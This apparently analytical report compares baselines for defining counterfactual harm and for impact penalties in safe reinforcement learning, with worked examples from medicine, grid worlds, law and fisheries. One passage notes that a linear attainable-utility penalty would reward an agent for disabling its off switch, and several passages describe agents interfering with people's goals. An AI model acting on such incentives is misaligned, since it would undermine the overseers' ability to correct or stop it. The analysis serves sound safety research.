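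Richens and colleagues give harm extra weight by subtracting *λ* times the harm from the person's utility. They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. A somewhat lower dose than the one that works best on average reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

They give no general method for choosing the default and leave it to whoever asks the question, though they think the wording and setting usually imply one. If a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives no treatment and the patient dies, the natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor's expected harm is above zero. If a bystander with no duty of care does the same, with the same result, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is zero, though the failure to help may still be wrong. The default differs only because the doctor had a duty to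 act and the bystander did not.

Under a definition of harm that compares what happened with a default, the verdict can depend on what people are owed. A friend who keeps a set of golf clubs instead of giving it away does no harm, because nobody was owed the clubs. A shop clerk who keeps clubs that a customer has already paid for does harm the customer, because the default is to hand them over.

### When someone else would have done worse

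A default action does not solve the preemption problem by itself. Suppose Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him. If Alice takes the default action of not robbing him, Eve robs him instead and he loses the same amount. To count Alice's robbery as harm, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed as it actually was, so neither woman robs Bob in the comparison world. Alexander Turner did something similar in 2018, holding people's reactions to an agent fixed across the two worlds.

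Defining harm also requires choosing whether to hold other people's behaviour fixed. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. The cases have the same causal structure, and in each the outcome for Bob is bad but better than the one Eve had planned. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery, and some philosophers think she did not harm him in the shooting. Richens and colleagues get both results by holding Eve's behaviour fixed in the robbery and letting it vary in the shooting. They consider these two kinds of harm, and anyone who asks whether Alice harmed Bob has to say which kind they mean.

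### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms them if it also meets a third:

- **H1:** the person ends up below the default level.
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3:** the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

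H2 relies on a theory of causation by Joseph Halpern, one of the three. To test whether one event caused another, the theory allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. In the Batman example, Batman was already dead when the cannonball hit, so it did not kill him. If that fact is held fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

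In the golf clubs example, H2 holds because Batman's decision caused Robin to go without clubs, so whether Batman harms Robin depends on H1. If Robin had no reason to expect clubs, the default level is having none, and he is not below it. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, the default is having a set, and Batman harms him by keeping the clubs.

Their example of a restaurant tip has the same structure, with local custom setting the default. A customer considers leaving a tip but keeps the money. In the United States, waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, so the default is to receive one and the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is to receive none, so the same action does no harm.

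In their third example, an autonomous car approaches a stationary car on a highway. By its built-in standard, the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take control, but the car will hit the stationary one in 8. It steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 0 to the crash, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 1 to no injury, and they take no injury as the default.

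H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 holds because Bob's car did not hit the stationary car, and with that fact held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence. H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to the crash. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved safely. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, H3 holds too and the car strictly harmed him. Both sides can accept the same default and still disagree about which alternatives to compare.

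Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They say that reasonable people can disagree about it, and they regard this as a feature of their definition. For example, they think that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by ending the patient's life may be using different defaults. They describe a similar dispute about a hospital whose diagnostic software is more accurate overall than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy. The definition does not settle such disputes, but it shows exactly where the two sides differ.

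A default level may be impossible to reach, unlike a baseline produced by a default action. For a patient with an incurable disease, the default might be good health, even though surgery can offer only temporary relief. Without H2, a successful operation would count as harm because the patient remains below the default.

### Objections from each side

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never do harm under the other definition, because the formula compares the action with itself. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medication and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if standard care is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero.

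Richens and colleagues answer that choosing a default does not mean calling it harmless or right. For the allergic patient, the question is whether the drug itself did harm, so the default should be no treatment rather than standard care. This reply works for the example, but they chose standard care as the default for the negligent doctor. No fixed rule such as "compare with standard care" covers both cases, so someone has to interpret each question before applying the formula.

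Beckers and colleagues also complain that deciding which people's behaviour to hold fixed gives the modeller extra freedom to adjust the result. Richens and colleagues respond that researchers make the same kind of choice whenever they study the direct effect of a treatment.

They in turn argue that the definition based on a default level implies harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter would fire if the officer tried a rescue, and another fires if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. H2 therefore holds, and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

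In another example, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The default level of welfare belongs to Bob, the victim, rather than to each agent. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, that level has to be higher than Bob's welfare after the robbery. Alice could have prevented the robbery by giving Bob the clubs, so she counts as having harmed him too. If each agent has a default action instead, Alice's is to keep her clubs and Eve's is not to rob anyone, so only Eve does harm.

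Comparing with a default level can also miss a harm that someone else makes up for. If Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it out of pity, Bob is back at his default level, so H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

In a companion paper, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm against the best alternative. Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, since by the figures in the table 16% of patients die after treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2. This baseline may suit a doctor who can tell in advance which patients have the allergy, but it doesn't suit the usual question about a medicine, which is whether it does more damage than leaving the patient alone.

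### A circular ranking

With only two options, one of them is the obvious default. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show what can happen with three. They describe an imaginary set of tuberculosis treatments with six possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | death (1), 1/6 of patients | latent tuberculosis (4), 5/6 |
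| Strong antibiotics | extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 | cure with side effects (5), 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 5/6 | cure without side effects (6), 1/6 |

A new treatment harms a patient if the patient does worse on it than they would have done on the standard one. The rule is to switch if the probability of benefit is at least as high as the probability of harm. No patient can take two treatments at once, so trials give only a range for these probabilities:

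- Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients.
- Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3.
- No treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6.

A hospital that follows the rule would minimise harm at every step, yet it would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

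The circle depends on two features of the rule. The first is that the default changes with each comparison. If the hospital always compares with no treatment, the order from least to most harmful is no treatment, strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics. If it always compares with strong antibiotics, the order is strong antibiotics, weak antibiotics, no treatment. Each ranking is internally consistent, but the two conflict, and each has its own default as the least harmful option.

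The rule also counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Richens and colleagues' formula measures the size of each loss, and by their theorem, benefit minus harm equals a difference in expected utility, so its comparisons cannot form a cycle. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5. Giving harm more weight doesn't fix the counting rule. If harm counts more than twice as much as benefit, the rule never recommends strong antibiotics over no treatment or weak ones over strong, so the hospital keeps whichever option in each pair it uses as the baseline.

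Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call an interventionist definition, in which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. This definition always ranks treatments consistently, and a trial can supply the numbers because the definition doesn't require knowing what would have happened to the same patient on another treatment. But the ranking depends on the utilities assigned to the outcomes. With values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 for the six outcomes, strong antibiotics have the highest expected utility (6.0), followed by weak ones (5.0) and no treatment (about 4.2). With values of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, no treatment comes first (about 6.7), followed by weak antibiotics (about 5.8) and strong ones (5.0). Both sets of values keep the outcomes in the same order from worst to best, and a suitable choice of values can produce any order of the three treatments.

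The interventionist definition also can't distinguish between the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example, since both have an expected utility of 0.8. Anyone who thinks that killing a patient who would have recovered is worse than failing to save one will see this as a serious drawback. Richens and colleagues prove that if the person's utility depends enough on the outcome, any objective based only on actions and their outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least the same expected utility and less counterfactual harm, so the proof won't persuade someone who doubts that counterfactual harm matters.

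The practical objection is harder to answer. If a trial finds 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it, the expected harm could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. To learn that the harm is 0 for one treatment and 0.1 for the other, researchers need a causal model, which they can't derive from the survival rates alone.

### The comparison in recent work on safe learning

Two recent papers on AI use counterfactual harm and take the baseline as given. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about an AI's beliefs about the harm it does. They define the "counterfactual harm gap" of a decision as the utility that the AI expects someone to lose compared with a baseline decision. The definition doesn't specify which decision to use as the baseline.

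Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the comparison into training by subtracting a penalty from the outcome of each action. The penalty is proportional to the action's harm rate, which is the share of people who would have done better under a reference action. The designer can fix the reference action in advance by ranking the actions by severity or cost, as with surgery, chemotherapy and conservative medication, or take it from an existing policy.

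In a test on the records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, Li and colleagues sorted the drug combinations into four groups and used the group coded 0 as the reference. With a penalty weight of 5, the estimated harm rate fell from 0.268 to 0.081 and the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.11. These figures assume no correlation between how a patient would respond to the different drugs. The data cannot show what that correlation is, so they repeated the test with other values. With a perfect correlation, the harm rate was 0.113.

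The reference action has a harm rate of zero by definition, because nobody does worse on it than on itself. If the reference is the mildest treatment, such as medication, the penalty counts patients who suffer because they had surgery they didn't need, but not those who suffer because they got medication when they needed surgery.

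## When does changing the baseline change the decision?

In the medical examples, changing the default could reverse the choice between two treatments if harm counted for more than benefit, but not if the two counted equally. Impact penalties behave the same way. With one kind of deviation measure, the agent will choose the same action whichever fixed baseline the designer uses. The general derivation is original to this report, although published papers contain special cases of it.

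### When the baseline cancels out

Suppose each option *a* earns a task reward $r(a)$ and leaves the rest of the world with a value $v(a)$. The value could be the number of unbroken vases, for example, or the attainable utility of an auxiliary goal. The baseline has the value $v'$. A linear penalty charges the agent for losses against the baseline and credits it for gains at the same rate, so the total is

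$$r(a) - \beta\,(v' - v(a)) = r(a) + \beta\,v(a) - \beta\,v'.$$

If the agent's actions don't affect the baseline, the last term is the same for every option. Subtracting the same amount from every total doesn't change which is highest, so the agent chooses as if there were no baseline.

For example, option A has a task reward of 5 and leaves a value of 8, while option B has a reward of 3 and leaves a value of 10. The scale factor *β* is 3. With a baseline value of 9, A scores 5 − 3 = 2 and B scores 3 + 3 = 6. With a baseline value of 6, A scores 11 and B scores 15. B is ahead by 4 in both cases.

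Richens and colleagues give a medical example. If patients care only about survival, the treatment with the highest survival rate also improves most on no treatment, because the untreated survival rate is the same whichever treatment the doctor picks.

Krakovna and colleagues use a similar step in their future-task method. For a goal that is *n* steps away for the agent and *n*′ steps away for the reference agent, the truncated loss is

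$$\max(0,\,\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n},\,\gamma^{n'}).$$

The agent can't change the baseline term $\gamma^{n'}$, so that term is dropped and the agent's reward is the minimum. The baseline still affects the decision because $\gamma^{n'}$ also appears inside the minimum.

If a penalty applies at every step and the options take different amounts of time, the baseline may not cancel out. With a value of 8 and a *β* of 3, each extra step subtracts 3 from the agent's reward if the baseline is 9, which encourages it to finish sooner, but adds 6 if the baseline is 6, which encourages it to take longer. The weighting used in the future-task reward would avoid this for a fixed baseline value. It gives each step before the last a weight of 1 − *γ* and the last step a weight of 1, so the discounted weights add up to 1 however long the episode lasts.

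### Counting only losses, or counting all change

The truncated and absolute differences do not credit gains, so the baseline no longer cancels out. The table gives the scores of A and B under each rule.

| Deviation rule | Baseline 6 | Baseline 9 | Baseline 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A 11, **B 15** | A 2, **B 6** | A −1, **B 3** |
| Truncated difference | **A 5**, B 3 | A 2, **B 3** | A −1, **B 3** |
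| Absolute difference | **A −1**, B −9 | **A 2**, B 0 | A −1, **B 3** |

Under the truncated difference, neither option incurs a penalty at a baseline of 6, so A wins on task reward alone. At 9, only A falls below the baseline, and its penalty is large enough for B to win. The choice switches at a baseline of about 8.7. From 10 upward, neither option exceeds the baseline, and B leads by 4, as under the linear rule.

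Under the absolute difference, the choice switches at about 9.3. With a baseline of 6, B has a larger penalty than A because it leaves the world in a better state.

The absolute difference can even favour an option with both a lower reward and a lower value. Suppose option C has a reward of 5 and a value of 8, and option D has a reward of 6 and a value of 10. With a baseline of 7, C scores 2 and D scores −3. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent running a chemical plant discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. People would want this, but a penalty on all change discourages it. The truncated difference would neither discourage nor encourage it.

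The scale factor *β* limits how much the baseline can matter. A's task reward is 2 higher than B's, and its value is 2 lower. If *β* is below 1, the difference in value cannot outweigh the difference in reward, so A wins under all three rules with every baseline.

Among continuous penalty rules, only linear ones ensure that the baseline never affects the decision. Under any other continuous rule, the difference in penalty between at least one pair of options depends on the baseline. If the difference in the pair's task rewards lies between the penalty differences under two baselines, switching from one baseline to the other reverses the choice.

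### Why not use a linear penalty?

With a linear penalty, the designer would not have to choose a fixed baseline, but the protection that a good baseline gives would be lost. In the sushi world, suppose the value is 6 once the person has eaten the sushi and 10 if the agent takes it off the belt. The starting-state baseline is then 10 and the inaction baseline is 6. The penalties below are in units of *β*.

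| Deviation rule and baseline | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, starting state | 4 | 0 |
| Linear, inaction | 0 | −4 |
| Truncated, starting state | 4 | 0 |
| Truncated, inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute, starting state | 4 | 0 |
| Absolute, inaction | 0 | 4 |

Under the linear rule, taking the sushi is better by 4 with either baseline. The inaction baseline stops this interference only when the deviation rule gives no credit for gains. This agrees with the future-task experiments, where the agent interfered when it had no baseline policy.

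Another problem is that an agent can gain by disabling its off switch. The truncated difference does not count this gain, but a linear rule based on attainable utility would reward it.

### A baseline that moves with the agent

The stepwise inaction baseline depends on the agent's earlier actions, so it may differ between options. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, and without rollouts the stepwise penalty does not count the vase breaking later.

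Changing the baseline can change the decision even when the penalty is linear. Suppose that dropping the vase earns 5, carrying it downstairs earns 3, and a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, which is multiplied by a *β* of 3. With an inaction baseline and the penalty counted once at the end, dropping the vase scores 2 and carrying it scores 3, so the agent carries it. With a stepwise baseline without rollouts, dropping it scores 5 and carrying it still scores 3, so the agent drops it.

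Full inaction rollouts restore the cancellation. In a deterministic world, the rollout value from Krakovna and colleagues satisfies

$$RV(s_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s_{t-1}) + \gamma\,RV\big(s_t^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $s_t^{(t-1)}$ is the stepwise baseline. Using this equation to replace each baseline value makes most terms cancel when the penalties are added up. If the rewards have the same discount factor as the rollouts, and the world carries on under inaction after the agent has finished, the total is

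$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big[RV\big(s_t^{(t-1)}\big)-RV(s_t)\Big] = RV(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,V(s_t).$$

$RV(s_0)$ depends only on the starting state, so the agent can't change it. The rest depends only on what actually happens. A linear stepwise penalty with full rollouts therefore leads to the same choices as a linear inaction penalty.

A linear rule changes the results for the open door and the red light. Opening the door reduces the agent's reward by *β* because the vase will break, and closing it restores *β*, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The car loses *p* when it sets off and regains *p* when it brakes for the pedestrian, so braking yields 100 and running the light yields 100 − *p*. The failures in these examples came from combining a moving baseline with a rule that gives no credit for preventing a loss. Crediting gains fixes these failures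 but brings back the incentive to take the sushi.

### When losses weigh more than gains

The harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues credits gains, but at a lower rate than it charges for losses. With *λ* as the extra weight on harm, their theorem gives an expected score of

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a] + \mathbb{E}[b\mid a] - (1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid a].$$

When *λ* is 0, this is just the expected utility of the action, and the default drops out.

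Richens and colleagues' example of an investment assistant shows how large the effect can be. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. They use leaving the investment unchanged as the default. The table adds cancelling it as an alternative default, with harms calculated from their figures.

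| Action | Expected return | Expected harm, default unchanged | Expected harm, default cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $158 | $180 |
| Make the clever trade | $110 | $0 | $27 |
| Cancel | $80 | $51 | $0 |

If *λ* is 0, the assistant multiplies the investment by 20 with either default. If *λ* is 20, it makes the clever trade when the default is to leave the investment alone and cancels the investment when the default is to cancel. Alice's preferences about money are the same in both cases.

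People's own choices show a similar pattern. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people judge risky options by gains and losses from a reference point rather than by final wealth, and that a loss generally matters more to them than a gain of the same size.

An invented example without risk shows the effect. One job pays $50,000 with 20 days of holiday, and another pays $45,000 with 30 days. If a day of holiday is worth $400, the first job is better by $1,000, so anyone who counts losses and gains equally would choose it. But suppose losses count double. Someone with the first job would lose $5,000 in pay by switching, which counts as $10,000, and gain $4,000 of holiday, so they stay. Someone with the second job would gain $5,000 in pay and lose $4,000 of holiday, which counts as $8,000, so they stay too.

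The value function in prospect theory also normally flattens as gains or losses grow, so the step from a gain of $100 to one of $200 counts for more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. The reference point can therefore affect the choice even when every option is a gain. The truncated and absolute differences do not flatten in this way, so moving the baseline from 6 to 7 in the example of A and B leaves the gap between their scores unchanged.

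Giving losses more weight also makes a penalty harder to estimate. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) studies statistical losses (scores to minimise) that depend on what would have happened under other decisions. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment they received is unrelated to how they would respond. Data can then determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each decision. A linear penalty has this form, but the truncated difference does not, because it requires comparing two outcomes for the same person, and we can observe only one of them. This is why survival rates alone could not determine the expected harm of a treatment.

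### When the designer has not priced the changes

Under the truncated difference, the baseline sets the point where a change starts to count as a loss. The choice of baseline matters most when the designer has not said how much each change is worth. A designer who had assigned a value to every change and counted gains at the same rate as losses could use any fixed baseline without changing the decision, though episodes of different lengths would complicate this.

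Lindner and colleagues show what can go wrong when a penalty doesn't weight effects by how harmful they are. The agent in their chemical plant is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Suppose one reaction releases 4 kg of toxic waste, another releases 10 kg of oxygen, and both earn a reward of 20. At a penalty of 1 per kilogram, the toxic reaction scores 16 and the harmless one scores 10. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the toxic reaction keeps the higher score until the penalty is large enough to make the agent shut the plant down.

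If the designer sets a penalty of 5 per kilogram for toxic waste and 0 for oxygen, the toxic reaction scores 0 and the harmless one scores 20. With a linear rule, the harmless reaction still scores 20 more than the toxic one even if the baseline is a plant that already releases 4 kg of toxic waste. With the truncated difference and that baseline, the first 4 kg carries no penalty. Both reactions then score 20, and the agent has no reason to choose the harmless one.

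The general formula for relative reachability and attainable utility allows each state or goal to have its own weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, because people care much more about keeping some states reachable than others. Lindner and colleagues consider specifying these values an open problem, and warn that a designer can get them wrong as easily as the original reward.

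## Is the present state of the world a fair reference point?

A designer who cannot list what people value may be able to learn some of it from how they have arranged their surroundings. If a vase beside a busy path is still whole after years, the people who use the path have probably taken care not to knock it over. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Such a structure does not form by chance, so somebody must have cared enough to build it, and a visitor knows without being told not to knock it down.

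The best argument for protecting the present state is that people have spent a long time changing the world to suit themselves, so most further changes are likely to make it worse. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* gives this as the reason people often want a robot to do nothing by default, and Lindner and colleagues think impact penalties in general rest on the same assumption. The argument directly supports the starting-state baseline, and it also supports the inaction baseline if the world would stay much as it is without the agent.

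### Inferring preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns the argument into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. A person, Alice, acts in a room for *T* steps before the robot starts. The robot observes only the state she leaves behind, $s_0$, and estimates which preferences would have made her likely to leave the room that way.

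The robot already knows how the room works, including which actions break a vase. The designer has also listed the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights *θ*. The algorithm assumes that she nearly always picks the best action when a mistake would cost her a lot, but acts almost at random when her options are about equally good. The probability of the observed state is then a sum over every past that could have led to it:

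$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm looks for the weights that make this probability highest, allowing for a prior guess about them. It adds the resulting reward to the reward for the robot's task.

Suppose Alice can walk straight through a vase or take a detour and lose 1 point. If she doesn't care about the vase, the standard formula for such choices gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*), about 0.27, that she takes the detour. If she would lose 4 points by breaking it, the probability is about 0.95. A robot that starts out thinking these two cases equally likely should put the chance that she cares at 0.78 after one walk that leaves the vase intact, and at 0.98 after three. If she never had a reason to go near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

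Shah and colleagues compared their agent with three others in small grid worlds. One had only the task reward, one was also penalized for changing features from their starting values, and one used relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In these tests, their algorithm knew where Alice had started.

| World | Task reward only | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
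|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Apples to harvest, with no task reward | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Train needs a battery, task reward includes this | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| Train needs a battery, task reward omits this | fail | fail | fail | pass |
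| Vase that Alice never had reason to pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The agent with the starting-state penalty immediately broke the toy train, which kept it in the same place. This is the same kind of interference as in the sushi experiment. The algorithm that inferred preferences gave no weight to the train's position, because assuming a preference about it did not help explain the state Alice had left.

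The battery world has a side effect that people want. Alice has used one of two batteries to keep the train running, and in the harder version the robot's task is only to reach a door. Both penalties count using up the last battery as a side effect, but the inferring agent delivered it to the train. The agent also wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because wanting to get rid of them would explain a missing battery about as well as wanting to run the train.

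In the last world, the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, so its survival gave the robot no information, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm considered every possible starting position for Alice, including some from which her shortest route would have broken the vase, the robot avoided the vase.

The results also depend on how long the algorithm assumes Alice has been acting. If it overestimates this, the robot still tends to learn what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But the robot becomes worse at learning tasks. If it assumes that Alice took 100 steps to collect two apples, it will infer that she didn't want apples much. Shah and colleagues were also unsure that a robot should act on inferred tasks, because it might carry them out instead of the task Alice gave it.

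### What happened to the method

The 2019 algorithm has to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in small worlds, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the full list of pasts with neural networks that simulate backwards from the observed state. The agent learned from a single snapshot of a simulated robot balancing on its front leg, including its joint speeds, and could then balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over.

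They also tried a simpler method that treats the snapshot as the goal and rewards the agent for staying close to it. On a task that involved running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 from one snapshot, compared with 5,730 for the full method and 13,361 for an agent trained on the true reward. On a pendulum-balancing task, it scored 6 out of 1,000, while the full method scored 303. It also failed in several of the 2019 grid worlds, while the full method succeeded wherever the 2019 algorithm had. Rewarding an agent for preserving the present state can therefore work as well as working out how that state came about, but not reliably.

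Research on tidying robots still uses this idea. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) has a robot decide where new objects belong by looking at where people have put the existing ones. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds the option of not placing an object, and notes that methods relying on context alone may struggle in sparsely filled rooms. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because these agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe.

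### Whose arrangement does the present state record?

A state can persist without anyone wanting it. Lindner, Shah and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be. Unfinished plans can also mislead a robot. If it is switched on halfway through a kitchen renovation, it might conclude that the owner prefers not to have a sink.

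People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but human effort did not put it there, so Shah and colleagues expect their algorithm to miss this preference. If the algorithm attributes every human effect to a human goal, it might also wrongly infer that people wanted more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, because they have raised its concentration by burning fuel.

In the carbon example, an impact penalty discourages an agent at a chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide, even though it could do so at no cost. The present concentration of carbon dioxide is a by-product of other activities, so the argument that people have already arranged things to suit themselves gives no reason to protect it.

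A penalty on the mass of the plant's waste favours the toxic reaction over the one that releases oxygen. Lindner and colleagues attribute this to the deviation measure, not the baseline. A clean river is a good reference state, but it doesn't show which waste does more harm.

Evidence from the past could sometimes fill that gap. If earlier operators had paid to filter out the toxic waste but released the oxygen, a robot could infer that they minded the waste and not the oxygen. But if nobody had ever run the toxic reaction, the robot would learn nothing from the clean river, just as it would learn nothing from the vase that Alice never passed. An agent that discovers new reactions is especially likely to lack this evidence.

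The method also assumes that a single person arranged the world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that in any realistic setting many people act at once and constrain one another, and expect this to require new algorithms. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement* observes that even within one home, unwritten habits may develop through conflict.

A council puts a metal bar across the middle of a park bench to stop people from lying down. A robot that treats the bench as the work of one imaginary resident would infer that "people" want the bar, although those who used to sleep there do not. The bench reflects the wishes of whoever had the power to change it. The people who slept there left the bar in place because they couldn't remove it, and an algorithm that overlooks this will mistake their lack of power for consent.

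### Entitlements that courts treated as neutral

American constitutional lawyers have argued over a similar question since the early twentieth century. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that the Court chose the wrong baseline by treating the existing distribution of wealth, and the common-law rules of property and contract behind it, as natural. The Court therefore saw enforcing those rules as inaction and changing their results as taking sides.

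Two US Supreme Court decisions on minimum wages show how the baseline can change the description of the same payment. In 1923, the Court struck down a minimum wage for women on the ground that it forced employers to support workers who were poor for other reasons. In 1937, it upheld a similar law and described low wages as a subsidy to employers, because the public had to support the workers they underpaid. The employer subsidises the worker if the baseline is the market wage, but the public subsidises the employer if the baseline is a wage the worker can live on.

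Sunstein extended the argument in a later book, *The Partial Constitution*. He held that the status quo rarely results from natural forces alone, because laws of property and contract have shaped the distribution of resources in America for centuries.

Historians can reject Sunstein's account of the judges and still accept his point about baselines. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* challenged the claims that the Court saw the common law as part of nature and set out to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article was not a work of legal history, but thought Bernstein's picture incomplete. Whatever the judges believed, a legal entitlement is not neutral merely because it is older than the proposal to change it. It may still be just, but its defenders need to give some reason besides the fact that it already exists.

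An impact penalty with a starting-state baseline protects existing entitlements. Suppose an agent allocates water among farms, and one farm has been getting 80% of it. Moving to equal shares counts as a large impact, while renewing the old shares every year counts as none.

### When the reference point drifts

The present state can also be the result of a long decline. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, described this problem in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts, the stocks have fallen further, and it takes the lower level as normal. Scientists thus gradually come to accept the disappearance of species and set poor targets for restoring them.

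Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting caught in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden, because nobody could sell them at the time. A scientist whose records began decades later might not have known that tuna belonged in those waters.

If a stock falls by 20% during each of four careers, each scientist who measures from the start of their own career reports a loss of 20%, but only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the original stock remains. An agent with a starting-state baseline would understate the total loss in the same way if its operators restarted or replaced it from time to time, because each new start would make the earlier losses part of the baseline. Keeping the first baseline forever would avoid this, but somebody would still have to explain why the count begins there and not fifty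 years earlier.

### The no-action alternative

Environmental law usually compares a project with what would happen without it, rather than simply with the present. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, US federal agencies must study the effects of major projects and of alternatives to them, including taking no action. In 1981 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, gave "no action" two meanings. For a new project, it meant not going ahead. For land already under a management plan, it meant continuing with the plan, because the Council saw no practical use in studying an alternative with no management at all.

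The guidance also said that the no-action alternative should include other people's reactions. For example, if refusing permission for a railway to a facility would lead someone to build a road instead, that alternative should include the extra lorries.

Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the Act in 2023, and in 2025 the Council withdrew the regulations that had required it since 1978. The requirement now rests on the Act and on each agency's own procedures. The 2023 text requires agencies to analyze any negative environmental effects of not going ahead, so they can't assume that the no-action world is harmless. European Union law requires a developer's report both to describe the current state of the environment and to outline how it would probably change without the project.

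In both systems, the comparison informs the decision but does not determine it. An American agency may choose a project that differs greatly from the no-action alternative, provided it has studied the consequences properly. An impact penalty, by contrast, reduces the agent's reward for departing from the baseline.

People's moral judgements also seem to depend on what would happen otherwise. In *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, Engelmann and Waldmann analysed 432 people's judgements of an act that helps one group but kills ten members of another, such as diverting a river from one village to another. People judged the act much more justified when it saved the first group from death than when it improved lives that were already normal. This difference affected their judgements far more than whether the act helped 1 person or 100.

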